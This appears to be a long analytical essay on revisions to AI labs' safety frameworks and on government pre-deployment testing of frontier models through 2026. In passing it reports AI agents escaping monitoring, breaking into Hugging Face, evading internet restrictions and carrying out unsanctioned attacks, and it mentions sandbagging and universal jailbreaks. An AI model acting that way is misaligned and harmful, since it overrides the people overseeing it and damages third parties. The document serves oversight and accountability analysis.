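Revising a rule shortly before it applies is weak evidence that a company wants to escape it, because a conscientious company might do the same. People read a rule closely only when they are about to use it. How much the company avoids by revising the rule is more informative, and in February that was modest. Crossing the threshold would have required security that Anthropic already had and a written case that it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level, but not a pause. The company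 had already promised reports on sabotage for its strongest models, and it published one that same day.

### What happened after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the text four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the changelog covers all four revisions.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework, released in April, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where no clause requires it. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, and it should be coded as "clearer" because the company was already free to consider pausing. Version 3.2, released later that month, should be coded as "stronger" because it gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults. The trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers.

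The threshold for automated research became clearer and narrower. It now requires either AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of progress, meaning two years' progress in one, that is plausibly due to automation. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, the threshold is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year. The July revision settled a hard case in Anthropic's favor. The company has not crossed the threshold if AI is speeding up research dramatically but other factors are slowing it enough to keep overall progress constant.

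The July revision also shows that the choice of baseline matters within a single company. Version 3.0, from February, gave all regular-clearance staff the full text of risk reports. Version 3.4 guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly edited one. That is weaker than the February version but stronger than version 2.2, from May 2025, under which most staff saw only summaries.

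The promises that replaced the pause can be checked, and so far Anthropic has kept them. It published risk reports in February and August 2026. The August *Risk Report* (2026) lists numbered claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the ways each claim might be wrong. According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low. METR's public criticism is better evidence that outside review is working than simple approval would have been.

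Version 3.0 also created a "roadmap" of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public but not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one of them in October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that matched all the participants in its reward program for outsiders. Because Anthropic set the goal, chose the test and graded the result, this is better evidence that it did the work than that the goal was difficult. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company will also publish a policy proposal on the speed of AI research by that date.

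### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models from low to critical in four risk areas. The April 2025 revision weakened the treatment of one area, persuasion, by dropping it from the framework. Fortune reported that OpenAI would instead deal with manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring use after release.

The change to release decisions is harder to code. OpenAI's old rule barred the release of any model whose risk was above "medium" after safeguards. The new rule allows the release of a model rated "high", a level that describes what the model can do before safeguards, if the safeguards are judged sufficient. Fortune's contrast between the old "medium" limit and the new permission to release "high" risk models therefore compares levels measured differently. The rule became vaguer because a judgment about safeguards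 replaced a fixed limit, but it isn't clear that it became weaker.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's framework now also lets the company adjust requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk doesn't rise. This makes the framework weaker, but outsiders can hold OpenAI to that condition. At the same time, OpenAI promised to publish reports on its safeguards with each new model.

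The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose from vague wording. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released the model without required safeguards against misaligned behavior. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. In July, the models that broke into Hugging Face reportedly ran by themselves for days, which would seem to meet that standard, according to Fortune (2026). Under OpenAI's interpretation, the safeguards were therefore probably required by July. Yet OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

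OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its safety framework. It also made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. An observer can't classify the rewrite from its announcement, but can record the monitoring as a change in practice that adds about 20 percent to the computing those runs need.

Who makes safety decisions at OpenAI is also in dispute. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it. If the company's next framework names the people who sign off on a model, outsiders will be able to judge who decides without relying on either account.

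OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, lists "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers, alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control. Those four headings match the EU's code of practice, so regulation probably led OpenAI to restore the manipulation category it had dropped. Calvin's list includes a related complaint about Anthropic, which also has a second document for legal compliance. He says that document contains no binding provisions on internal use. Anyone comparing versions now has to check which document a company means when it claims to have followed its framework.

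### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI on manipulation. Its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework had no threshold for manipulation, but the September 2025 version added one. The September version also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Both changes strengthened the framework. But Google DeepMind had already described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

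Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It commits Meta to halting development of a model that poses a critical risk Meta can't reduce. However, a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Meta's model is no longer unique once a rival's can do the same thing. The framework therefore has, in effect, a waiver for competition, although no clause states one explicitly.

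xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final text within three months, but took until August. The final version sets numerical limits, which most frameworks avoid. One condition for release is that a model lies less than half the time on a public test of honesty. Any outsider could check that, and it would still permit a model that lies in 49 percent of cases. The final text is clearer than the draft, and on this point it is a very weak promise.

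The most common change across these companies is a provision that makes a safeguard depend on what competitors do. The provision is reasonable for any one company, but when all of them have it, each can cite the others to justify weakening its safeguard, and no written commitment holds independently of the rest.

### What the scoring studies measure

Three projects have graded companies, each on something different.

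Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four groups: how a company identifies risks, analyzes them, treats them and governs the process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Almost no framework specified the capabilities at which the company would pause development, so few companies had made the promise that Anthropic later removed.

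In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues scored 16 companies on whether they had kept eight voluntary commitments made to the Biden White House from 2023 onward. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. But the researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so a zero on this commitment may reflect either poor security or a lack of disclosure.

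The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses a panel of experts to grade companies on both their documents and their conduct. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D.

All of these scores predate version 3.0, and a total score can hide the kind of change that version made. Suppose a study weights the four SaferAI groups equally, and a company starts with scores of 30, 30, 40 and 40 percent, an average of 35. The company then drops its pause clause, which lowers its score for treating risks from 40 to 25, and adds public reports, which raise its score for governance from 40 to 60. Its average rises to just over 36. These numbers are invented, but real averages can hide a dropped clause in the same way, so a score should come with the clause table behind it.

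### The pauses of 2026

In the same year that Anthropic's text became weaker on pausing, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused.

| Company and month | What stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of one type of training, its largest planned run, and some research on Astra, its next model | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking |
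| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training, for several weeks | The discovery that its own models had breached real systems |
| OpenAI, September | Training and other work in which its most capable models used tools; the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent that got past internet restrictions; poor results in internal tests |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

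Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) detailed OpenAI's August measures, and Anthropic described its own in a post on 31 August. The Press Trust of India covered OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters reported on the shelved release.

These pauses could reflect a habit, a reaction to accidents, or a concern for publicity. If pausing were a habit, companies would sometimes pause without an accident, and would follow rules they had written in advance. If they were only reacting, every pause would follow an accident, and the pauses would stop in years without one. If they wanted publicity, the pauses would barely disrupt the business and would come when the company wanted attention.

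The first three cases look like reactions, since each followed something that had gone wrong. OpenAI's August pause also had some basis in its safety framework. The April 2025 version calls for a halt at the critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the preliminary evidence about that threshold and the Hugging Face incident. It is hard to know whether the clause would have led to a pause without the break-in.

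Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that safety governance had become habitual. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any incident had prompted the delay. Mathur notes that a few months often separate the leading American companies, so if Anthropic's lead were three months, the six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. The company had gone public eleven days before announcing the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI for research on future models.

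The headline on that story, however, is broader than the facts, since Anthropic had continued to release updated models, according to the same report. The delay was announced in an essay arguing for new legislation, so it also served as advocacy. There had already been many incidents in 2026, including Anthropic's own, so "no incident" means only that there was no new one.

A company can publicize a safety measure and still be sincere about it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, so that those companies will copy it. On this view, a safety measure works partly because people hear about it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that recruits' answers are reliable, because candidates who want a job may name whatever practice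 they think will please, and rivals may then misjudge what matters to recruits.

The stronger objection is that no clause required the November delay. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to delay only in two situations, both defined in relation to competitors, and the company claimed neither. It also held back Mythos in the spring because of the model's hacking ability, which isn't one of the policy's four thresholds. In both cases the company did more than its policy required. This is the reverse of the usual decoupling and is welcome, but it depends on the judgment of whoever runs the company, the kind of arrangement Huntington thought least stable.

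So the record supports a willingness to pause after accidents, and it includes one costly delay that no accident prompted. It doesn't yet show that pausing is routine. A second such delay, or a written rule that would have required the first, would help show that it is.

### The White House accord as a dated promise

The September accord is not legally binding, but unlike most promises in company frameworks, it now includes dates. An observer can decide in advance what the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) should have done by each date.

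| Date | Promise | Evidence that would only satisfy the wording | Evidence of a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team | An existing safety team under a new name | New staff, and a named head who can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | An outside auditor | A name | Published terms: what the auditor sees, who can dismiss it, and whether it may publish |
| 31 January 2027 | A meeting of the oversight committee | A statement that it met | A decision that the meeting changed |

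Because the companies only "aim" to hold the January meeting, missing it would break no firm promise.

Anthropic's policy sets standards for outside reviewers of its risk reports that could also be used to judge the auditors. It rules out organizations with a financial interest in the company and warns against teams whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. A large accounting firm would probably pass the revenue test but might lack the technical skill. A small specialist in AI testing would have the skill, but because its main customers are frontier developers, it might fail the revenue test. If all six companies choose accounting firms, the audits will probably check little beyond procedure.

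The same result would be stronger evidence of the accord's effect at some companies than at others. Anthropic had committed to outside evaluators with employee-like access before the accord, and Amodei reports that they have begun work, so an Anthropic auditor in December would be weak evidence that the accord changed anything. Meta and xAI had the lowest grades of the five signatories named in the safety index, so an independent auditor with published terms at either company would be much stronger evidence.

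Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company also have publicly traded shares. A false statement to investors about an auditor could lead to a securities case, even though nobody could sue over the accord. Naming an auditor in a filing to the stock market regulator is therefore better evidence than naming one in a blog post.

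## Judging pre-deployment testing agreements

Government testers were examining unreleased AI models well before the September accord asked companies to hire auditors. The UK institute had started by February 2024, about six months before the US center signed its first agreements.

A signed agreement is weak evidence that testing takes place. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding. A company could sign the same memorandum whether it planned to hand over every model or only one or two. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would have a 90 percent chance of signing if testing had become routine and a 60 percent chance if testing were mostly for show. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a signature would raise an observer's confidence that testing was routine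 from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

### Six questions to ask about an agreement

The answers to six questions carry more information than the signature.

- Coverage: which developers have signed, and do they submit every major model or only the ones they choose?
- Timing: how long before release do testers get the model, and does "release" mean release to the public or to selected customers?
- Depth: do testers see only the finished product, or also a version without its safeguards?
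- Publication: can outsiders read the findings, including those that embarrass the company?
- Consequence: does anyone have to act on the findings?
- Exit: who can end the arrangement, and how quickly?

Agreements that do well on some of these questions tend to do badly on others. Companies show more to testers who promise secrecy, so outsiders may hear the least about the most thorough tests. Judging agreements only by what testers publish would therefore underrate the serious ones.

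### The American agreements since August 2024

The first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, soon led to public results. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of the UK institute's publications, includes two pre-release evaluations that the institute ran jointly with the US center. The evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in November 2024, and the one of OpenAI's o1 appeared in December. At the baseline, then, the US center covered few companies but did well on timing and publication.

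Both agreements survived the change of government. NIST (2025) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements after tests by the center and the UK institute, and both companies described the changes on their own blogs. This is the best public evidence that anyone acted on the center's findings. It is stronger than a statement by NIST alone because the companies did not have to credit the testers.

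On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that the center had renegotiated its older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed that the two older partnerships are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

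The two announcements describe different aims. In 2024 the center planned to study "safety risks" and ways to reduce them, and to work with the UK institute to advise the companies on safety improvements. In 2026 it stressed national security and the state of international competition in AI. But the 2026 announcement gives better evidence that the testing is thorough. It says developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers see what a model could do for someone who got past its protections. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. The 2024 announcement mentions none of this, although the center may have worked this way from the start.

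Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier lab now took part, but that depends on which labs count as major. The five participating companies did not include Meta or Nvidia, which also develops models. Only four of the six companies that signed the September accord had announced testing agreements by May. The announcements also don't show whether a company must submit all its major models.

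NIST also announced in May that the center had "completed more than 40" evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, kept that wording, but some other reports changed "completed" to "published". Forty published evaluations would give outside researchers a large public record to check, whereas a completed evaluation may have ended in a private conversation with the developer. In June, officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments.

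The number also doesn't show how many models the center tested before release. NIST's wording covers tests before and after release, and a model that testers examined separately for hacking and for biological risks might count twice. The UK institute's figure of more than 30, from the end of 2025, counts models, so the two figures use different units and don't show that the American center has done more work.

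If all 40 evaluations came after the first agreements, the center completed about two a month over 20 months. When NIST updates the count, an observer can calculate the new monthly pace by subtracting 40 and dividing by the number of months since May 2026. If the pace were still about two a month with five companies instead of two, each company would on average get less than half as much testing, which would be drift even though the total kept rising.

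### The executive order of June 2026

Four weeks after the May agreements, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a second way for the government to examine models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) run it. They must consult the White House's cyber director and science adviser, and the Commerce Department through the head of NIST, but the order doesn't mention the center.

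The agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and the NSA director decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together. The stated aim is to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

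Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered one day would still comply. The period ends when the model is released to partners, although the law firm King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) described it as ending at the public release. If a company gave partners a model four weeks before the public, the government could see it up to 58 days before public release. If partners and the public got it on the same day, the government would have at most 30 days.

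An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared the texts and reported that some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The only other notable change it found was that the commerce secretary was added to the list of officials to consult. King & Spalding, citing Politico, attributed the draft's withdrawal to David Sacks, the former AI czar, who had urged the president to reconsider.

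*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing a White House official, that the agencies finished the framework by the August deadline. Meeting a deadline is modest evidence of institutionalization, since the government had missed or dropped others, including the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule. But the framework tests only for hacking ability, not for biological weapons risks or models escaping control. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), it also applies only to closed models, whose developers keep control of them, and it was unclear whether the White House would ever release the details.

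The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, which would not depend on developers' money because their contracts limit outside work. This would take time, which matters in a 30-day window. Still, the threshold's secrecy is easier to defend than the lack of outside review, because the centers already have secure facilities and could check classified tests without making them public.

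A voluntary process may also become a legal expectation over time. The law firm McDermott, in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, warned developers that the framework could become a "standard of care", the level of caution that courts expect of a responsible company. No court has taken that view so far, but if one did, a developer that skipped the review and then caused harm might have to explain why it skipped it.

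### What the UK institute tests and who can stop it

The UK institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by its director at the time. Its work covers hacking, chemistry and biology, and alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. It has also looked for early signs that models can copy themselves, and for sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. With OpenAI and Anthropic, its staff found dozens of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse, including new universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's protections across many topics.

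The terms are voluntary. Britain has wider memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all of which include a commitment to work with the institute. A research partnership with Google DeepMind adds shared data and joint publications. On 5 May 2026, Microsoft agreed to work with the institute, and NIST announced Microsoft's agreement with the American center.

The institute does best on publication. On 28 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack compromises software or services that other people rely on.) An institute that wanted to please developers would have little reason to publish that. It also disclosed a failure of its own, in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a routine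 test. Deeper testing makes it more likely that testers will cause harm, so an institute's own incident reports are worth reading alongside its findings about companies.

Events in September 2026 showed how easily someone outside the agreements could interrupt them. On 1 September, Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving it to the institute, which it had never left out before, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the US had access to the model. Later that month, the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic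 to withhold models from UK agency*.

The US request concerned the order of testing, although headlines made it sound like a ban. A senior US official defended it as existing policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The UK institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy allowed British access after an American review or it was newer than the official claimed. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

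Under the two-occasion rule, the British tests of Anthropic's models come close to counting as abandoned. The institute missed Mythos 5.1 and reportedly Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. Its tests of OpenAI's models don't count as abandoned, because it examined Astra. Since the obstacle is gone, Anthropic's next major release should show whether September was only an interruption. The larger weakness will remain either way, because a foreign government with no part in the agreements was able to halt some of this testing by asking.

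| Question | US center's agreements | June 2026 order | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Five American companies | Any developer of a closed model that is highly capable at hacking | Most leading Western developers, by choice |
| Timing | Before and after release; no announced minimum | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Often before release; no announced minimum |
| Depth | Often without safeguards; some classified work | Hacking ability only | Hacking, biology, chemistry, safeguards and alignment |
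| Publication | Halted in June 2026 | None promised | Regular, including unfavorable findings |
| Consequence | Voluntary improvements | None required | Voluntary improvements |
| Exit | Either side | The developer, by staying out, or any president | Either side, and in practice the White House |

The consequence row is the weakest across all three arrangements. No developer has to change a model because a government tester finds a problem.

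### Influence in the Mythos and Fable decisions

Testers without legal power can still have influence if the people who have that power listen to them. The clearest case to check is the US government's decision in June 2026 to block two Anthropic models.

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model for general use in the same class as Mythos, on 9 June. On 12 June the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company shut both models down for everybody (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Two weeks later the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. The department relaxed the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored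 access to Fable 5, according to a later Fortune (2026) story.

The Commerce Department issued the order, but Transformer described it as the result of a contest among people close to the president, in which the center played only a peripheral part. It cited a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions, none of whom worked at the center. Transformer also credited the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, rather than the center, with pressing the department to reopen access.

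However, there is a reasonable case that the center knew about the models and had some access to the people making the decisions. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the models could do. His staff seem to have tested the blocked model days before it went offline, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. According to Anthropic's statement, the US government also helped probe Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

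Briefings and meetings would probably take place whether or not anybody valued the center's opinion, so they are only weak evidence that anybody did. The timing of the government's objection is more informative. If the center's tests had persuaded officials that Fable was dangerous, they could have objected before the launch instead of three days after it. By Anthropic's account, the government objected because someone had shown it a jailbreak, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company argued that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without the jailbreak.

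Anthropic was a party to the dispute, so its account may be incomplete. New evidence can also justify overruling an earlier test, and the center may have confirmed the jailbreak in secret. Still, the public record is consistent with the center supplying technical knowledge and others making the decision. The center's influence may have been greater in the two weeks of talks that followed, when Fall's meetings took place, but no published account links the terms of the reopening to his office's findings.

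OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process the same month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the administration had asked the company to limit the release, and a source told Axios that OpenAI had kept the White House informed of the model's capabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this wasn't the company's "preferred long term model". Transformer's sources again said the center had little involvement.

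The center seems to have had more influence on companies' engineers than on its own government. Its tests with the UK institute led to security fixes in 2025, while the government's most forceful intervention of 2026 relied on export controls, which need no testing agreement. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, treats the June order and the Fable directive as signs of the same shift toward handling access to frontier AI as a security matter. If so, testers could gain access to officials while the public learns less about why officials act.

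A written decision that cites the center's findings would be strong evidence of influence. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Observers can apply that standard to the next intervention by checking whether officials cite a specific test result and whether the company had a chance to respond to it.

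### A tally that readers can repeat

System cards, the reports that developers publish with a model, offer a check that doesn't depend on government announcements. They often name outside testers and describe what those testers found, so anyone can use them to keep a tally of outside tests.

1. List every major frontier release since January 2025, using the companies' own announcements.
2. Open each model's system card and record any government or independent tester that it names.
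3. Record whether the tester had access before release, and to whom the company was releasing the model.
4. Record whether the card describes a finding, and whether the company changed anything because of it.
5. Keep "no" separate from "not stated".

The order of the steps matters because starting from the UK institute's list of evaluations would leave out the models nobody tested and make testing look nearly universal. Counting only named testers also helps. Anthropic said that "multiple private third-party organizations" had probed Fable, but outsiders can't check the work of unnamed organizations.

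The eight rows below are a first pass based on the UK institute's list, company statements and press reports. The open cells still need to be looked up in the cards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a row because Anthropic described them in a single card.

| Release | US government testing | UK institute testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Open | Yes, before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Open | Yes, but the model had no general release |
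| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Open | Yes, timing open |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes, before release | Yes, before release; findings in the card |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | White House informed; testing open | Yes, timing open; findings in the card |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Probably, since US testers had access | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Open | Yes, before release |
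| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | White House asked for it; result open | Reportedly not |

The UK institute had access before release in three of the eight cases and apparently lacked it in two. The other three depend on timing or on what counts as a release, so the institute had early access in 38 to 75 percent of cases. For the US government, only one case is confirmed and one more is likely, so its share could be from 13 to 100 percent. That range is too wide to show whether American testing has grown or shrunk, and it suggests that outsiders can follow the British tests much more easily than the American ones.

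The cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable show the same contrast. According to Transformer, both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. The center may have found nothing, or it and the developers may have kept its findings secret. It may also have tested mainly what the models could do, while the British testers attacked the safeguards. The lack of findings credited to the center is therefore only moderate evidence that it did less.

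A system card is a limited source because the company decides what goes in it. A developer could name a tester who had the model for two days and leave out one who had it for a month and complained. Comparing the card with testers' own publications catches some of these omissions, and the UK institute's list makes the comparison easy. No such list is available for the American center's more than 40 evaluations.

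The eight rows also cover only Anthropic and OpenAI, which have worked with government testers since 2024, so they probably make the industry look better than it is. The next rows should cover releases from Google, Microsoft, xAI and Meta. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed with the center in May 2026, so if the agreements are working, the cards for models they released after that date should begin to name the center. If a company's cards for two successive major releases don't mention the center, and neither NIST nor the company reports a test, the observer should stop counting that company's signature as evidence of testing.

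## Measuring research output and research funding

A tester's own publications are better evidence of its work than a developer's system card, but they are easy to miscount. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US center had stopped publishing its research, but the center had issued new guidance with two security agencies a month earlier. Whether the two conflict depends on what counts as research, so an observer has to define that before counting publications.

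### Rules that make a count repeatable

A count needs a frame, meaning a complete list to count from. "Every item on the institute's updates page between 1 January 2025 and 26 October 2026" is a frame. "The reports that made the news" is not, because journalists favor alarming results. Each item then gets a type:

- Model assessment: results for particular, named models.
- Research: a study, method, benchmark or software tool.
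- Guidance: advice to developers or other testers.
- Grant notice: money for outside researchers.
- News: partnerships, plans, and reports on the institute's own incidents.

The types can move in opposite directions. An office that has lost access to new models could go on writing guidance for years.

The observer should also record each item's risk area and depth, since a count gives a short notice and a long report the same weight. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2's general ability, hacking, safeguards against biological misuse and resistance to hijacking, and published a 21-page report. Six days later, CAISI and UK AISI jointly released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covers only hacking, and its overall score for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The testers ran fewer evaluations than usual because of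 how the model was hosted.

Joint work between institutes belongs in each institute's count but only once in the field total. A partner company's publications should go in a separate column.

Official lists can be incomplete. Of the center's two assessments that July, a mid-November copy of NIST's list of AI updates includes only the one of Kimi K3, while the center's own page featured only the one of GLM-5.2.

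### What the US center stopped publishing

The instruction became public on 9 June 2026 in a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times also ran. According to the Hindustan Times version, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the June executive order. The center kept evaluating models internally. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House in a letter to let the center publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

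The center then published two assessments in July. The table compares the center's output in the year before the instruction with its output in the five months after, using NIST's lists and the individual reports.

| Type | June 2025 to 9 June 2026 | 10 June to mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese models | 3 | 2 |
| Assessments of American models | 0 | 0 |
| Method papers and posts | 5 | 0 |
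| Guidance and reviews of practice | 3 | 1 |

The first row covers a group of DeepSeek models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking soon afterwards, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and then GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The center published more assessments per year after the instruction than before it.

The center's last full assessment of a named American model was its joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, eighteen months before it was told to stop in June 2026. In between, it described security fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic but published no comparable report on any of their models. American models appear in its reports on Chinese models, but only for comparison. The June instruction therefore can't explain the lack of public findings on American models, which began around the change of government.

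A halt that lasted only while agencies implemented the order would have covered July and ended in August, since agencies reportedly finished by their deadline that month. But the center published reports in July, and its page showed no new assessments in late November. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the halt. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the center to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, according to NIST, so its staff already had an instruction to continue. Budd's letter may also have helped, though only its timing suggests this. Neither possibility explains the lack of new assessments since July.

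Four months without a new assessment is only moderate evidence that the center has stopped publishing them. It published five in about fourteen months, an average of about 1.4 every four months. If assessments appeared at random at that rate, there would be a 24 percent chance of none in four months (e^−1.4). The gap is therefore about four times as likely if publication has stopped as if it has not. An observer who was 50 percent confident that publication had stopped would become about 80 percent confident.

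The Associated Press story on ABC News is accurate if "research" means model assessments since the summer, but too broad if it means everything the center produces. The story also dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, but at least one senator, Budd, had asked in a letter two months earlier. Perhaps a wider inquiry began in August.

The October guidance deals with AI agents that act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. The trade site ExecutiveGov reports that the center wrote the guidance's ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA. They include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. If the center had switched entirely to security against foreign adversaries, it would probably have dropped this work. The security agencies' involvement shows that the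 work can overlap with security against foreign adversaries.

The other new item is Scale AI's DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which FedScoop described in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale, a company that builds tests for AI systems, ran about 30 models on it and found that they often recognized a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. The government chose the subject, but Scale published the results and would like to build more such tests, so DualChem is better evidence of a working partnership than of the center's own output.

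The partnership began in February 2025, so the first benchmark took more than a year and a half. Research published in 2026 partly reflects staff and agreements from 2024 and early 2025, so a cut made this year might not show up in publication counts until 2027 or later.

### The UK institute's output in 2025 and 2026

UK AISI's output is easier to count because the institute lists its posts on one page. It published 23 in 2024, 33 in 2025 and 41 in 2026 up to 26 October. Some posts have no date or category, but their position on the page shows the year and their titles usually show the subject.

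| Type | 2025 | 2026 to 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Model assessment | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 18 | 24 |
| Guidance | 4 | 4 |
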